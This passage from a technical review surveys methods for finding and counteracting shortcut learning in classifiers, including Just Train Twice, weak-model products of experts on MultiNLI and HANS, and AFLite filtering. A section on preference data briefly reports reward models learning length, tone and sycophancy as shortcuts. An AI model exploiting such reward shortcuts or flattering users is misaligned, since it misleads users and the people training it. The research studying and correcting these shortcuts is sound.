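| Waterbirds on water | 2.40 | 22.0% | 53% | 136 | 13% |
| Landbirds on land | 0.02 | 73.0% | 1% | 4 | 0.1% |

More than half of the images in the error set follow the shortcut, and nearly all of these are waterbirds on water. Liu and colleagues suggest that they are there because waterbirds are a rare class, making up 23% of the training images. A network trained only briefly tends to predict the common label in uncertain cases, so it makes more mistakes on the rare one. Waterbirds, whether on water or land, make up about 72% of the error set.

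The recall is also high only for waterbirds on land. The first network correctly classified almost two thirds of the landbirds on water, so the error set contains only about half of the 240 images that conflict with the shortcut.

The same calculation for CelebA gives an error set of roughly 14,000 photographs. About three quarters of them show blond women, 9% show blond men (the worst group), and most of the rest show men who are not blond. The first network made its mistakes mainly on blond people, who are 15% of the training set.

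On CivilComments, the error set is nearly identical to the rare class, toxic comments. Every group of toxic comments has an enrichment of about 8.5, whichever identity the comments mention, while every non-toxic group is below 0.1. The worst group's recall and enrichment imply that the first network misclassified about 11.3% of all comments, which is also the share of toxic comments in the dataset. It seems to have labeled almost every comment non-toxic. Repeating its mistakes is then nearly the same as repeating the toxic comments, which would explain why balancing the classes works equally well. Liu and colleagues note that label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

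MultiNLI has balanced classes, so a rare label can't be the explanation there. The first network misclassified around 60,000 of the 206,175 sentence pairs. About 96% of those misclassified pairs have no negation in the second sentence, so the negation shortcut makes no useful prediction for them. Most of these errors probably occur because the task is hard for a briefly trained network, and have little to do with the shortcut.

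### Why such a mixed list helps training

Liu and colleagues changed the Waterbirds error set in two ways to see which of its properties matter. When they removed all the waterbirds on water, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead swapped each flagged image for a random one from the same group, it fell only to 86%. The second network evidently needs roughly the right number of images from each group, but which images they are makes little difference.

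The flagged waterbirds on water are useful because of how they change the group counts. In the original training set, 1.6% of the birds on land and 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, so the background is a very good clue to the type of bird. If the 257 flagged images appear 100 times each, these shares become about 56% and 67%, and the background is little help. If the flagged waterbirds on water were not repeated, the share on land would still be 56%, but the share on water would drop to about 13%. A network could then use the opposite shortcut and associate water with landbirds.

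Part of the six-point drop may therefore come from a λ that no longer suits the smaller error set. Liu and colleagues raise this possibility for a related test, in which they removed either all the aligned or all the conflicting examples without choosing new settings. Either removal substantially lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Another test replaced the flagged aligned images with random aligned images chosen regardless of class, about three quarters of which would be landbirds on land. This lowered worst-group accuracy significantly. Replacing the flagged conflicting images with random conflicting ones lowered it only slightly.

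Even a perfect list of counterexamples does worse than this mixed one if all its members get the same extra weight. Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight all and only the examples that conflict with the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached only 75.9%. They point out that this leaves the classes unbalanced. For example, repeating all 240 counterexamples 19 times would make the background uninformative, but waterbirds would still be only 23% of the data. On CelebA the result was 57.2%, compared with 81.1% for JTT, but there the conflicting examples include non-blond women, who are already the largest group.

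### Using the flags for detection

The swap experiment shows that a random draw with the same group proportions would have worked almost as well, so a good result after retraining is weak evidence that the individual flags are correct. Someone who wants to find the counterexamples, perhaps to inspect them or to build a harder test set, needs the individual flags to be correct.

Most of the pictures in the Waterbirds error set show waterbirds, and most of those waterbirds are on water. The set is more informative if a person looks at each class separately. Of the roughly 73 flagged landbirds, about 95% are on water, compared with 5% of all landbirds. Of the 185 flagged waterbirds, about a quarter are on land, compared with 5% of all waterbirds. The contrast among the landbirds would be hard to miss, even for someone who did not know about the shortcut.

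Yang and colleagues make this separation part of their method, SPARE. They train a network for an epoch or two, cluster the examples of each class separately by the network's outputs, and then sample more often from small clusters. Clustering each class separately prevents a rare class from filling a cluster at the expense of another class. They found that JTT fails to flag many minority examples, which is consistent with the low recall for landbirds on water.

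One experiment applied JTT's way of repeating examples to SPARE's clusters to test whether better groups alone would help. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.2%, compared with 83.1% for JTT, but both figures vary by more than three points between runs. The full SPARE method reached 91.6%, so its way of sampling seems to matter at least as much as its better detection.

They also tried both methods on Restricted ImageNet, a set of ordinary photographs in nine broad classes, with no planted shortcut. They looked through SPARE's clusters and found that the network associated green leaves with insects. They then labelled the backgrounds of the insect and frog pictures by hand, and calculated that JTT had identified 82.6% of the minority examples and SPARE 92.8%. Retraining with JTT raised accuracy on the minority group of frogs from 80.8% to 92.3%, but lowered it on the minority group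 of insects from 91.7% to 75.0%.

Wrongly labelled examples, like rare classes, can add false alarms to an error set, as *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) points out.

### Choosing the settings without group labels

JTT trains without group labels but depends heavily on them to choose *T*, λ and the other settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell further, to 44.1% and 24.4%. All four results obtained without group labels are below those of standard training in the same study, although standard training was tuned with group labels.

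Tuning for average accuracy leads to the wrong choices because the counterexamples hardly affect the average. It tended to select networks with weaker regularisation and longer training, the conditions under which a network memorises its exceptions. In the re-run by Idrissi and colleagues, tuning for average accuracy lowered JTT's worst-group accuracy by 19.7 points, averaged over the four datasets. The drop was 15.6 points for standard training and 13.1 for class balancing, so JTT's was the largest of the three, though not by a wide margin.

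In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested JTT on four datasets that they had altered to contain a known shortcut. On test data without the shortcut correlation, they measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one.

| Dataset and shortcut | Standard training | JTT, tuned without groups | JTT, tuned with label and shortcut groups |
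|---|---|---|---|
| Odd and even digits; background colour | 0.792 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Chest X-rays; pacemaker | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.791 |
| CelebA hair colour; gender | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.943 |
| Toxic comments; mention of gender | 0.805 | 0.786 | 0.831 |

Without group labels, JTT clearly helped only on the digits, which Alloula and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the task. Knowing the relevant groups helped on the X-rays and the comments, but more detailed groups were not always better. When the X-ray groups were also split by the patient's sex, the AUC fell to 0.682, below that of standard training. Cross-Risk Minimization, a later method, is meant to remove the need for group labels in tuning as well.

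The method is sensitive to when the first network is stopped. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues varied *T* between 20 and 100 epochs and found high worst-group accuracy only from about 40 to 60. Many of the network's mistakes have nothing to do with the shortcut if it is stopped too soon, and it has learned or memorised many of the counterexamples if it is stopped too late.

With more than one shortcut, there may be no good stopping point. Yang and colleagues report results on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object in the picture both predict the type of car. Training the first JTT network for two epochs instead of one made the final network depend less on the object but much more on the background. The drop in accuracy caused by an unusual object shrank from 13.3 points to 5.3, while the drop caused by an unusual background grew from 8.1 points to 23.3.

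Early stopping also relies on the network doing worse on the counterexamples at first and improving later. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, found the opposite on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell as training went on. They compared several ways of selecting held-out examples for retraining a network's last layer. Worst-group accuracy was 65.8% when they selected the examples with the highest loss under an early-stopped network, and 79.1% when they selected those on which the early-stopped and fully trained networks disagreed most.

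Disagreement has the advantage that it doesn't matter which of the two networks relies more on the shortcut. However, random selection reached 80.5% on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues balanced the classes during retraining in every case, which seems to provide most of the benefit on that dataset. On MultiNLI, retraining on the early-stopped network's errors did better than either alternative, reaching 73.3%, compared with 70.7% for disagreement and 65.0% for random selection.

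The validation set can be small. Liu and colleagues got 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the usual validation set, or 119 images, and 76.0% with a twentieth. The smaller set would contain only about seven waterbirds on land, so a single image changes the measured accuracy on that group by about 14 points. On CelebA, JTT lost no accuracy with a twentieth of the validation set, which is still 993 photographs.

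Anyone who has the group labels needed to tune an error set can also use them in quite a simple way, by training on them directly. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained a network in the standard way, then retrained its last layer with group DRO on half of the group-labelled validation set, keeping the other half for tuning. On Waterbirds this gave 88.2% with a tenth of the labels and 87.8% with a twentieth. With the full validation set, the method beat the published JTT results on all four datasets, by 1.0 to 7.4 points.

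### Fixed and recomputed error sets

JTT computes its error set once, although the second network's mistakes change as it learns. Liu and colleagues tried updating the set during the second training run. They computed the first error set after 50 epochs as before, then replaced it every *K* epochs with the second network's current mistakes. They chose the other settings separately for each *K*.

| Epochs between updates | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
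|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 77.1% | 72.1% | 86.8% | 88.6% |
| Average accuracy | 89.2% | 86.3% | 91.4% | 93.1% |

Frequent updates removed most of the gain over standard training, while rare ones did no harm. This is probably because, as the second network stops relying on the shortcut, as intended, its mistakes become less informative about which examples conflict with the shortcut. Once the network classifies a counterexample correctly, that example loses its extra weight, and the network can start relying on the shortcut again.

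A related method, CVaR DRO, always trains on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss. It reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds. Waterbirds on land made up a varying 1% to 10% of its high-loss set, compared with a steady 19% of JTT's error set. At times, the high-loss set contained as few as 20% of all the waterbirds on land.

Learning from Failure updates its example weights at every step, but it computes them partly from a separate network that stays biased. Its results and those of Just Train Twice suggest that the model used to flag examples must keep relying on the shortcut, whether or not the flags change.

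### Flagging after training has finished

The blur test that Kumar tried on Waterbirds, described earlier, does not require choosing when to stop training. A fully trained network makes almost no mistakes on its training examples, but it may classify them in different ways. Kumar argues that the network uses one shared rule for the examples that follow the shortcut and has to memorise the others individually. Disturbing the input should change the memorised answers more often.

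The blur removes fine detail but leaves colours and coarse shapes. It changed the prediction for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water.

Kumar's precision of 36.6% and JTT's 19.1% are not directly comparable, because Kumar's figure counts both conflicting groups as correct, while JTT's counts only waterbirds on land. The comparison comes out differently when both are measured on the same basis. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the two papers' group counts and rates.

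| Waterbirds | JTT's error set | Kumar's flags |
|---|---|---|
| Images flagged | about 257* | 462 |
| Precision, waterbirds on land only | 19.1% | 8.4%* |
| Precision, both conflicting groups | about 46%* | 36.6% |
| Recall, waterbirds on land only | 87.5% | 69.6% |
| Recall, both conflicting groups | about 49%* | 70.4% |

Kumar's method flags more of the counterexamples overall than JTT does, but it also raises more false alarms. Nearly nine tenths of these false alarms are landbirds on land, the largest group, while waterbirds on water have the lowest flag rate of any group. The rare class therefore does not fill the list of flagged images as it does in JTT. Kumar balances the classes separately, by splitting each class into flagged and unflagged images and sampling all four sets equally often.

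The method needs no group labels and no stopping point, but someone still has to choose the disturbance. Kumar did not test other strengths of blur, and Waterbirds may suit the strength used unusually well, because a forest and a lake are easy to tell apart by colour alone. If the shortcut were a fine detail, such as a photographer's signature, the blur could erase it, and the network might then change its predictions on the examples that follow the shortcut.

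## Small and briefly trained language models on sentence-pair datasets

On MultiNLI, the error set of Just Train Twice had little to do with the negation shortcut. Two groups got a clearer signal from the same dataset by training deliberately weak language models and looking at their confidence as well as their errors. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, trained a full-size model on very little data. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained a very small model on all the data.

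Both groups used versions of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT learns general patterns from a large body of text, and researchers then train it further on a particular task. The full-size version in these experiments has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

### Natural language inference and word overlap

The task in MultiNLI is natural language inference, and its three labels are entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction and neutral. If the first sentence is "The cat caught a mouse", then "An animal caught a mouse" follows, "The cat caught nothing" contradicts it, and "The cat was hungry" is neutral.

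Besides negation, word overlap is a well-known shortcut in MultiNLI. Pairs that share most of their words are usually labelled as entailment, so a model can do well by counting shared words. This rule fails on "The cat caught the mouse" and "The mouse caught the cat".

HANS, a test set from 2019, measures how much a model relies on word overlap. It has 30,000 pairs made from templates, all with high overlap, and the second sentence follows from the first in only half of them. A model that goes by overlap alone gets all of that half right and all of the other half wrong, so it scores 50% overall.

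### A full-size model trained on 2,000 examples

Utama and colleagues began by planting a shortcut to see whether BERT learns simple cues first. They added a digit to the second sentence in 30% of the MultiNLI pairs. The digit encoded the correct label in 60% to 90% of these pairs, depending on the run, and was misleading in the rest. While training BERT on the whole dataset, they tested it on two sets of pairs that differed only in whether the digit was correct.

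Early in training, accuracy was about 100% on pairs with the right digit and close to 0% on pairs with a misleading one. The effect was clearer when the digit was more reliable. Nam and colleagues found the same order of learning in images, though a digit that encodes the label is a much simpler cue than word overlap.

Saving BERT at this early stage would give a biased auxiliary model, but one with very low confidence in its predictions. After one pass through 5,000 examples, it gave most of its predicted labels a probability of around 0.4, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three labels. Several passes through a smaller sample produced a biased model with confident predictions.

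The weak model's confidence matters because the method uses its probabilities as scores. In the simplest version, the main model trains with each example weighted by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the weak model's probability for the correct label. Suppose the weak model gives its preferred label a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.3. An example it gets right then has a weight of 0.6 and one it gets wrong has a weight of 0.7, so the weights barely differ. If the preferred label gets 0.95 instead, the weights are 0.05 and at least 0.95.

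Utama and colleagues chose the weak model with a rule that requires no knowledge of the shortcut:

- Its accuracy on training examples it has not seen should be around 60% to 70%.
- More than 90% of its predictions should have a probability above 0.9.

They tried samples of 500 to 2,000 examples and one to five training passes. For MultiNLI they settled on three passes over 2,000 examples, about 0.5% of the roughly 392,000 pairs in the full training set. For an easier dataset of paraphrases they settled on four passes over 500 examples. The weak model then scores the rest of the training set, so nearly all examples are scored by a model that has not seen them, and memorisation is not a problem.

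The rule checks how accurate and confident the model is but not what the model relies on. If 65% of a dataset had the same label, a model that always predicted that label with high confidence would pass. Its errors would be the examples from the rarer classes, much as they were for Just Train Twice on toxic comments.

Utama and colleagues trained ten weak models, with different random samples and starting weights, to check what the models relied on. They then built two simple classifiers, one using word overlap and one using only the second sentence. For each one, they split the MultiNLI development set into examples the classifier got right (easy) and wrong (hard).

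| Simple classifier | Weak models on easy examples | Weak models on hard examples |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 79–85% | 56–59% |
| Second sentence only | 72–77% | 48–50% |

The gap was similar in every run that converged. One run never got past random guessing, but such runs are easy to notice and discard. The weak models evidently learned both shortcuts, but they also got about half of the hard examples right. Some of those may be hard for only one shortcut. Even so, a list of the weak model's errors would miss about half of the examples that either simple classifier gets wrong.

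### A 4-million-parameter model trained on everything

Sanh and colleagues limited the model's capacity instead. They trained their weak model, a two-layer BERT with about 4 million parameters, on the same data as the main model. It reached 67% accuracy on the MultiNLI development set, within the range that Utama and colleagues aimed for. It scores the same examples it was trained on, but a model this small has much less capacity to memorise exceptions.

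They then went through 1,000 training examples that the weak model got wrong with the highest confidence:

| Weak model's wrong answer | Share of the 1,000 errors | Share of the 1,000 errors that also fit a known shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46% | 43% (negation in the second sentence) |
| Entailment | 51% | 43% (at least five shared words) |
| Neutral | 3% | – |

About 93% of the false contradictions therefore contain a negation. Figures in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) imply that only about 14% of all MultiNLI pairs that are not contradictions have a negation in the second sentence. The word lists differ slightly, but not enough to explain the gap.

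These 1,000 examples are a small part of the error set. If the weak model does about as well on the training data as on the development data, it misclassifies around 130,000 pairs, and many of the other errors may just be difficult pairs. Selecting only the most confident errors gives a much purer list than taking all of them, but lowers recall.

On HANS, the weak model was right on 99.80% of the pairs where overlap gives the right answer and on 0.44% of those where it doesn't. Its errors are therefore almost exactly the pairs that break the overlap shortcut. The split is less clear on MultiNLI, because two sentences usually overlap only partly and several shortcuts may be present at once.

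### Product of experts

Both groups used the weak model's predictions to train the main model through a product of experts, a technique that Geoffrey Hinton introduced for other purposes. The second network of Fazla and Hashemi, described earlier, trains in the same way. The method adds the two models' logits, the raw scores for each label before conversion to probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The weak model stays frozen during training, and the main model makes predictions alone afterward.

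The effect is easiest to see with two classes, where each model has a single logit that is positive when it favours the positive class. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>) turns a logit into a probability. If *m* is the main model's logit and *w* the weak model's, the loss on a positive example is

$$L=-\log\sigma(m+w)=-(m+w)+\log\left(1+e^{m+w}\right)$$

Since *w* is fixed, the gradient for the main model is

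$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}=-1+\frac{e^{m+w}}{1+e^{m+w}}=-\left(1-\sigma(m+w)\right)$$

The minus sign means that training pushes *m* up. The size of the push is the probability that the two models together still give to the wrong class. For a main model that has no preference yet (*m* = 0), it depends entirely on the weak model:

| Weak model | *w* | Its probability for the correct class | Size of the gradient |
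|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| Undecided | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Confident and wrong | −4 | 1.8% | 0.982 |

An example that the weak model gets confidently wrong has about 55 times as much influence as one it gets confidently right. When the weak model is undecided, training proceeds as it ordinarily would.

Weighting examples by 1 − *p* would give the same ratio at this point, but the two methods diverge as the main model learns. For the example that the weak model gets confidently wrong, once *m* reaches 4, the main model alone gives the correct class a probability of 98.2%, and the weighted gradient has shrunk to about 0.018. With a product of experts, the gradient is still 0.5 because the two models' logits cancel, so the main model has to outweigh the weak model's mistake as well as get the answer right.

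The opposite problem can occur on examples that follow the shortcut. If *w* = 4 and *m* = −1, the two models together give the correct class a probability of about 95%, so the gradient is only 0.05. But the main model is used alone at test time, and alone it gives the correct class only 27%. A product of experts can therefore make the main model worse on ordinary examples.

### Gains and costs

This happened on HANS. The table gives the results of Sanh and colleagues, averaged over six runs. The last row is for training with some of the ordinary loss added back.

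| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 66.93% | 99.80% | 0.44% |
| BERT, standard training | 84.52% | 98.12% | 26.74% |
| BERT, product of experts | 81.35% | 81.13% | 56.41% |
| BERT, product of experts plus ordinary loss | 83.32% | 94.51% | 41.35% |

The main model gained about 30 points on the pairs that break the overlap rule but lost 17 on those that follow it and about 3 on MultiNLI. Its accuracy on all of HANS rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. Using the ordinary loss restored much of the lost accuracy but removed half of the gain.

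Utama and colleagues got almost the same result with a product of experts and their own weak model. They reached 68.5% on HANS, compared with 61.5% for standard training, and 80.7% on MultiNLI. Limiting the weak model's data or its size thus seems to work about equally well on this dataset.

The drop in performance was larger on paraphrases. Quora Question Pairs contains about 362,000 pairs of questions, labelled as duplicates or not. PAWS, the matching test set, has pairs with high word overlap that may or may not mean the same thing. Utama and colleagues trained BERT on the Quora data with examples weighted by 1 − *p*. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall for one class.

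| Test pairs | Standard training | Weighted training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 17.6 | 69.9 | +52.3 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 48.7 | 43.7 | −5.0 |
| Quora, non-duplicates | 92.9 | 86.7 | −6.2 |
| Quora, duplicates | 87.9 | 75.7 | −12.2 |

When they instead built the auxiliary model by hand to capture word overlap, non-duplicates in PAWS gained only 33.6 points, but duplicates gained 1.0 point rather than losing 5.0 as they did with the automatic version. The automatic version seems to reduce the weight of more examples, including many needed to train the main model.

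To limit such losses, Utama and colleagues gradually flattened the weak model's probabilities during training, so that its influence faded. With moderate fading, the gain on PAWS non-duplicates was still 44.2 points, and the loss on duplicates shrank to 2.3 points. With complete fading, the main model's results fell back to those of standard training, apparently because it can still pick up the shortcut late in training.

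Sanh and colleagues tested the product of experts on question answering. They trained on SQuAD, where the model finds the answer to a question in a passage, and tested on passages with a distracting sentence added. The F1 score on these passages rose only from 53.98 to 54.92, while the score on ordinary passages fell from 88.68 to 83.11. Adding the ordinary loss to the product of experts raised both scores, to 56.80 and 86.49. They suggest that the weak model had learned useful things about this task too, and that not everything it had learned should have been removed.

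These settings also may not all have been chosen fairly. Utama and colleagues chose theirs using only training data. In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) say that they tuned theirs on the challenge test sets, following earlier work, including that of Sanh and colleagues. They acknowledge that this assumes some knowledge of the shortcut.

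### How weak the weak model should be

Sanh and colleagues also tried larger weak models, with up to 41.4 million parameters. As the weak model grew, the main model at first improved on the HANS pairs that break the overlap rule and lost only a little accuracy on MultiNLI. With the largest weak model, it got 97% of the rule-breaking pairs right, but only 3% of the pairs that follow the rule and 28% of MultiNLI, which is worse than guessing. It had learned to answer "not entailment" when the overlap is high, so it was still using the shortcut, but in reverse.

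When the weak model is stronger, it is confidently right about most examples, including many that require an understanding of the sentences. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to the main model's gradient, so most of its training signal comes from the examples the weak model gets wrong, where the shortcut is misleading.

A shortcut that is almost always right causes a different failure. Sanh and colleagues planted a code for the label in 20,000 MultiNLI training examples and varied how often it was correct. When the code was correct in at least 60% of the examples, the product of experts was more accurate than standard training on test data where the code was random, but its accuracy also dropped as that share approached 100%. If the code is right 99% of the time, only 200 of the 20,000 examples contradict it. Finding them doesn't help much, because the main model still has to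 learn the whole task mostly from those 200.

Other groups looked for the weak model inside the main one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple yet Effective Self-Debiasing Framework for Transformer Models*, attached a classifier to each layer of BERT and trained it on the Quora pairs. Classifiers on the lower layers did almost as well as those on the higher layers on pairs that follow the overlap rule, but much worse on pairs that break it. The lower layers can therefore serve as a biased model without a separate training run.

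Ghaddar and colleagues had already used BERT's third layer in this way, training the biased classifier and the main model together. They found that the classifier still did too well on some difficult pairs, such as a contradiction between a man's knees hurting and his being in perfect condition, so they gave it less weight on examples where the main model still had low confidence. This reduced the share of training examples that the classifier got confidently right from 23% to 18%. The main model scored 71.2% on HANS with this step and 64.6% without it.

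### Repeating the experiment in 2026

A recent rerun found a much smaller benefit. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained BERT on MultiNLI in several ways, without using HANS to choose any settings. The third column below is calculated from the other HANS results.

| BERT training | MultiNLI | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 59.0% |
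| Product of experts, weak model | 82.5% | 90.3% | 29.3% | 59.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 79.7% | 82.8% | 33.8% | 58.3% |
| Product of experts, hand-built overlap model | 83.3% | 81.1% | 58.5% | 69.8% |

The weak model still shifted the main model away from the overlap rule, but the loss on one half of HANS almost cancelled the gain on the other. An auxiliary model built by hand to detect overlap did far better. In 2020, the automatic method had seemed to match hand-built ones. The difference may come partly from tuning, though HANS scores are also unstable. Standard training of the same BERT model gives overall scores between 52% and 62% in different studies, a range wider than most of the reported gains.

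Newer models depend less on overlap even without the weak-model method. DeBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, got 54.8% of the rule-breaking pairs right after standard training, close to the best result of Sanh and colleagues. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion parameters, got 36.4%. A 7-billion-parameter version not trained on MultiNLI got 88.9%, although its accuracy on MultiNLI itself was 73.8%, lower than BERT's. Alavi tested the weak-model method only on BERT, so these results don't show whether it would help the other models.

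Alavi also tried to use a model's mistakes to describe the shortcut. A language model compared pairs that were difficult for BERT with those BERT was most confident about, and proposed explanations, which were then tested. Most of the explanations that passed concerned style and sentence complexity, and none concerned overlap or negation.

A set of errors can contain a shortcut that is still hard to identify. In one run, 46% of the confident contradictions contained "no", compared with 4% of the difficult ones, which was evidence of a negation shortcut. But the language model mostly described such patterns as matters of style, and later checks rejected the rest. No one proposed overlap, because neither the language model nor the word counts captured the relation between the two sentences.

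### Testing a shortcut by editing the text

A pattern in the data or in a model's errors doesn't prove that the model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava test this directly by removing the pattern from a text while keeping its meaning, then measuring how the model's prediction changes. They find candidate patterns with a large language model rather than a weak one. It writes each pattern as a short computer program, such as one that checks for negation words, and statistical tests keep those that predict the label.

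Ten patterns from MultiNLI passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them, and RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained variant, relied on six. Removing the most common overlap pattern lowered the models' probability for entailment by about 15 points, and removing negation lowered their probability for contradiction by about 8 points. These results support Sanh and colleagues' interpretation of their weak model's errors. Neither model relied on the pattern with the strongest statistical link to a label, so judging reliance by correlation alone would have been misleading.

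On two datasets of film reviews, the same procedure found words such as "excellent" that predict the label well, but BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns that could be tested. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words that express an opinion are part of the task.

Rewriting a sentence to remove a pattern can also change it in other ways, and when several patterns occur together, the procedure removes them all at once. The measured effect may therefore overstate the role of any single pattern. The procedure also can't find shortcuts that are hard to express as a short program, such as a topic or a style.

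### Preference data

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, then train the chatbot to get high scores from that model. People tend to prefer longer responses, so the reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists tone and sycophancy among other shortcuts, and notes that labels for such features are hard to get.

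Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) came closest to the 2020 methods in *Loose lips sink ships*. They trained a main reward model with 7 billion parameters and a weak one with 560 million as a product of experts. To steer the weak model towards length, they gave it a higher learning rate and added noise to its input, which obscures a response's meaning but not its length. Unlike Sanh and colleagues, they trained both models at the same time.

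The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for one main model but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for another. In one experiment, the chatbot's average response length fell from 689 to 586, and human judges slightly preferred the new responses. However, when Shen and colleagues varied the weak model's size, its accuracy at predicting people's preferences was always within a point of the main model's. Either length and similar cues explain most of what these models could predict, or the weak model had learned much more than length.

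Later work on reward models has mostly taken other routes:

- *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small model to estimate how reward depends on length and then corrects for it. This requires knowing that length is the shortcut.
- *DynaCF* (2026) makes superficial edits to responses during training and changes the weight of pairs whose scores react strongly. This needs suitable edits but no weak model.
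- Ravuru and Srivastava applied their search to preference data and found patterns involving length, formatting and apologetic refusals. They had no reward model to test, so it is unknown whether one would rely on these patterns.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) also learns from a naively trained model, but applies to large language models more generally. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning reveal an unwanted factor that the data has linked to the task, such as a political slant. This gives a direction inside the model rather than a list of examples.

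The product of experts thus also works on preference data, at least for length, which researchers already knew was a shortcut. None of these studies uses a weak model's errors to find preference pairs that break an unknown shortcut and then checks whether the pairs do break it.

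## AFLite: removing the examples that simple classifiers predict

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, uses weak models to shrink the dataset, whereas the methods so far use a weak model to help train a second one. It trains many simple classifiers and deletes the examples they reliably get right. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues introduced it in *WinoGrande* (2019) while building a test of common sense. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues then gave it a theoretical basis in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) and tried it on standard text and image datasets.

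AFLite uses high predictability as evidence that an example follows a shortcut, whereas Just Train Twice uses a wrong prediction as a sign of a counterexample. The examples that remain after AFLite's filtering include more than counterexamples, because difficult, ambiguous and mislabelled examples are also hard to predict.

### The filtering loop

1. Fine-tune a large model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn each remaining example into a fixed list of numbers, its features.
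2. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the features of the first part and record its predictions on the second. Repeat with new splits, typically 64 times.
3. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that are correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, as long as they score at least 0.75 (the usual threshold).
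5. Go back to step 2 with the examples that are left. Stop when a round removes fewer than the fixed number or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

Suppose an example is held out 20 times and the classifiers predict its label correctly 17 of those times. Its score is 17/20 = 0.85, which is above 0.75, so AFLite removes it unless too many other examples score higher in that round. In that case, it stays and gets a new score in the next round.

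The new score may well be lower. Each round removes examples from which the classifiers learned the shortcut, so the shortcut predicts the remaining labels less well. Le Bras and colleagues compared the loop with a single round of filtering by one model. When both methods cut a language dataset to the same size, a strong model scored 72.1% after the single round and 62.6% after the full loop.

All the scores are held-out, so there is no need to stop training early to prevent memorisation.

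The loop approximates a problem that is too large to solve exactly. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the expected score of example *i*, the average over a dataset *S* is the accuracy that the classifiers can expect on unseen examples:

$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}s_i$$

Le Bras and colleagues call this quantity representation bias and look for the subset, above some minimum size, that minimizes it. The formula does not depend on why an example is predictable, so if the features captured the intended task perfectly, *R* would be 100% even on a dataset with no shortcut.

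### A planted shortcut

The first experiment used points in concentric circles, and the task was to tell which circle each point belonged to. A linear classifier can't do this from the two coordinates, but a more flexible one (a support vector machine) can. Le Bras and colleagues then gave 75% of the points extra features that reveal the class and gave the rest random noise instead, so a linear classifier could now succeed by using the extra features as a shortcut. They repeated this with four different gap sizes between the circles.

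| Gap between classes | Linear, before | Linear, after | Flexible, before | Flexible, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% | 53.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% | 53.4% | 83.8% | 70.7% |

Filtering lowered the linear classifier's accuracy to nearly 50%, the level of random guessing, while the flexible classifier kept most of its accuracy. This is the best case for the method, because the simple classifiers can represent only the shortcut. With features from a large pretrained model, simple classifiers may be able to represent more than the shortcut.

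### Accuracy before and after filtering

Most of the language experiments used SNLI, an older dataset similar to MultiNLI, with 550,000 training pairs and the same three labels. The features came from RoBERTa for SNLI and from the image classifier EfficientNet-B7 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AFLite kept 92,000 of the SNLI training pairs and 40% of ImageNet, and each random subset is the same size as the corresponding filtered set.

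| Dataset and model | Full data | Random subset | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| SNLI, BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa, second sentence only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| SNLI, people | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
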